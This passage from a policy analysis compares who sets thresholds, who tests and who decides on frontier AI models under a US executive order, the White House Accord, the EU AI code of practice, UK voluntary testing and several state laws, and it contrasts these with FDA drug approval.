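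These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the procedure than to the test questions, the results and perhaps the exact threshold. Rules about who may handle a model, how long a review lasts and how a hospital becomes a trusted partner can be published without revealing exploits or intelligence sources. Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but suggests a public screening test based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

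A public screen could cover more models than the secret threshold. If the screen flagged ten models a year for review and the NSA designated three of them, outsiders would learn which models the government had considered but not how it chose among them.

### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. People distrust developers' own determinations for the same reason. The NSA doesn't make money from selling models, but it can still write a bad test, and fewer people are able to spot the flaws in a classified one.

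The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are nonprofit organisations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cyber specialists, and restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud-computing services.

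The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. A water company that does not get early access currently cannot tell whether it was unqualified or overlooked.

The research centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, which is itself part of the Defense Department. How much they added would also depend on whether they could design their own tests. Suppose the NSA's tests would miss one dangerous model in five, and so would a centre's. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one dangerous model in 25. If the centre reran the NSA's benchmark, it would make many of the same mistakes, and both might still miss almost one in five.

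Two sets of tests would also be hard to fit into 30 days. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the department. They could save some time by checking the benchmark before a model arrived.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding.

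Each company promises four layers of checks. It will monitor its models' alignment and abilities, including in hacking and biology. An internal team will confirm that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a committee of independent board members will oversee the whole system. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord.

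The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The accord does not set a capability threshold or require companies to have one, so the auditor checks procedure, although a company could ask for more. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI runs its cyber tests on schedule and responds to every alarm without giving an opinion on whether Astra is Critical.

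*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

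The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. Cotra feared something close to this when she wrote that people were discussing auditing before there was anything to audit. Hiring early could still be useful if the auditors help make the standards checkable, but they would then be judging rules they had helped write. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could also pass six different audits whose results nobody could compare.

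### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, these include any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Developers must evaluate such models with state-of-the-art methods. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

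Under the code, each developer sets its own thresholds, called risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and the developer must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. OpenAI's definition of Critical fits the measurability requirement badly because it uses the word "many" without giving a number. The code also lists cyber-offence among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so Anthropic has to assess it for Europe even though its main safety policy has no cyber threshold.

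The code's rules for tests partly overlap with the international network's later guidance. A test must be internally valid, meaning that the result is sound within the test itself and does not come from a broken tool or a leaked answer. It must be externally valid, so that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do elsewhere. It must also be reproducible, so that someone with the same data, code and conditions would get a consistent result. Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could achieve.

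The code's requirements for external validity and reproducibility can conflict in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's test of Astra on an unnamed real browser has strong external validity, but outsiders can't reproduce it. A capture-the-flag task is easier to reproduce but has weaker external validity. A developer could meet the code's requirements more convincingly by using both kinds of test than by looking for one that meets them all.

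Developers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own tests. One of the two exceptions applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through a suitable assessment. To use it, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests, so OpenAI could not have used Sol as the comparison for that risk.

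The other exception applies when a developer searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible for an unusual test that few people can run. But good evaluators are scarce, so it could apply often, and the developer judges who is qualified.

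The developer also decides whether the overall risk is acceptable. When it puts the model on the market, it sends its reasoning and any outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. If it has serious concerns, it can require further safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

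Of the arrangements now in force, this one most clearly allows an outsider to overrule a developer. But the Commission would normally do so after release, and it would need enough specialists to challenge the developer's evidence. It could act because the tests were inadequate or because the model posed a serious risk, without settling whether the model had crossed the developer's threshold.

### The UK's voluntary testing

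AISI designs and runs its own tests and publishes many of the results, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It depends on developers for access to closed models, and a developer that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model, or none.

The institute's influence comes from its skill and reputation. If its Zero Energy results had cast doubt on OpenAI's Critical rating, it could have said so, but OpenAI could still have kept the rating.

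The institute does not want to impose the practices in its October 2026 plan as requirements, but they could still gain legal force abroad, where other bodies would have to enforce them. European law requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a widely accepted British method could help the Commission show that a developer's tests were out of date. California requires large developers to explain how they take account of standards and industry best practice.

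### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer can comply by stating that none were.

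The state doesn't set the thresholds, but it defines the catastrophe they should address as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is a much lower bar than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. To comply with the law, Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025, which does cover cyber-offence.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack that a skilled criminal steered throughout might fall outside that part of the definition, even if a model carried out most of it. Lawyers would then have to decide how much human involvement is enough to exclude an attack, as would anyone applying OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention".

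The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A court could therefore punish a company for lying about a test result, but not for an honest and reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish a framework. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit.

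The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes a new Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors will then be able to find failures that a published document would not reveal, such as filters that a company forgot to switch on.

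An annual audit is too slow to decide whether a particular model should go on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months, so a yearly auditor could arrive after customers had used all three. The audit could still improve later determinations by finding faults in how the company makes them, but a finding that the company broke its own rules would not replace its verdict on a model.

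| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who decides | What follows | Can an outsider overrule the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director; classified | The government | The NSA director | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | Not under the order; officials have intervened by other means |
| White House Accord | Nobody | The company; an auditor checks its controls | The company | Reports to a board committee | No |
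| European AI Act and code | The developer | The developer and, with exceptions, outsiders | The developer at first | Possible fines, restrictions or withdrawal | Yes, usually after release |
| UK institute | No binding threshold | The institute | The developer | Published findings | No |
| California and New York | The developer | The developer | The developer | Published framework; fines for violations | No, though a state can punish violations |
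| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Annual independent audit | No, the audit is a check on the company |

### How medicine divides the work

In the United States, drug companies run the trials of their own products but can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A company can agree with the agency beforehand on the design of an important trial, including what will count as success. It later submits data on individual patients. The FDA can reach its own verdict without repeating the trial, because its statisticians can reanalyse the data and its inspectors may visit the hospitals that took part.

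The FDA both sets the detailed standard and applies it, as the NSA appears to do. But the FDA's standards are public, and it often asks panels of outside experts for advice in open meetings, though the panels can't overrule it. In November 2020, almost all of the advisers on one panel found the evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab inadequate. The agency approved the drug in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. The public could see the disagreement and judge the agency's reasons, which it could not do with an NSA designation.

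A drug company must show that its product works, so a badly run trial usually hurts the company, but an AI developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold may benefit from a badly run test. Testing for rare side effects is a closer comparison, because a small trial will probably miss them. Regulators therefore don't leave the amount of testing to the company. International guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken a drug intended for long-term use before approval.

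If none of n people has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 1,500 people, that is 0.2%. An AI regulator could use the same rule to set a minimum number of attempts. If a model failed 300 independent attempts at an attack, its success rate under those conditions would probably be below 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. The regulator would also have to set the token budget and the standard of elicitation, because otherwise a developer could get 300 failures by using a poor scaffold.

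The main problem with copying drug approval is that it is slow. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, but only seven months passed between the launches of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, people might be able to download a foreign model with the same abilities by the end of a ten-month review.

The FDA's procedure for starting human trials is faster. A company sends the agency its plans and earlier test results, then waits 30 days. If the agency doesn't object, the trial can begin, but the agency can stop it if the risk to patients is unreasonable. Executive Order 14409 also allows up to 30 days, but gives the NSA no power to stop a model's release. If the government had that power and had to explain any use of it to the developer, it could overrule a "not crossed" verdict without having to approve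 every model.
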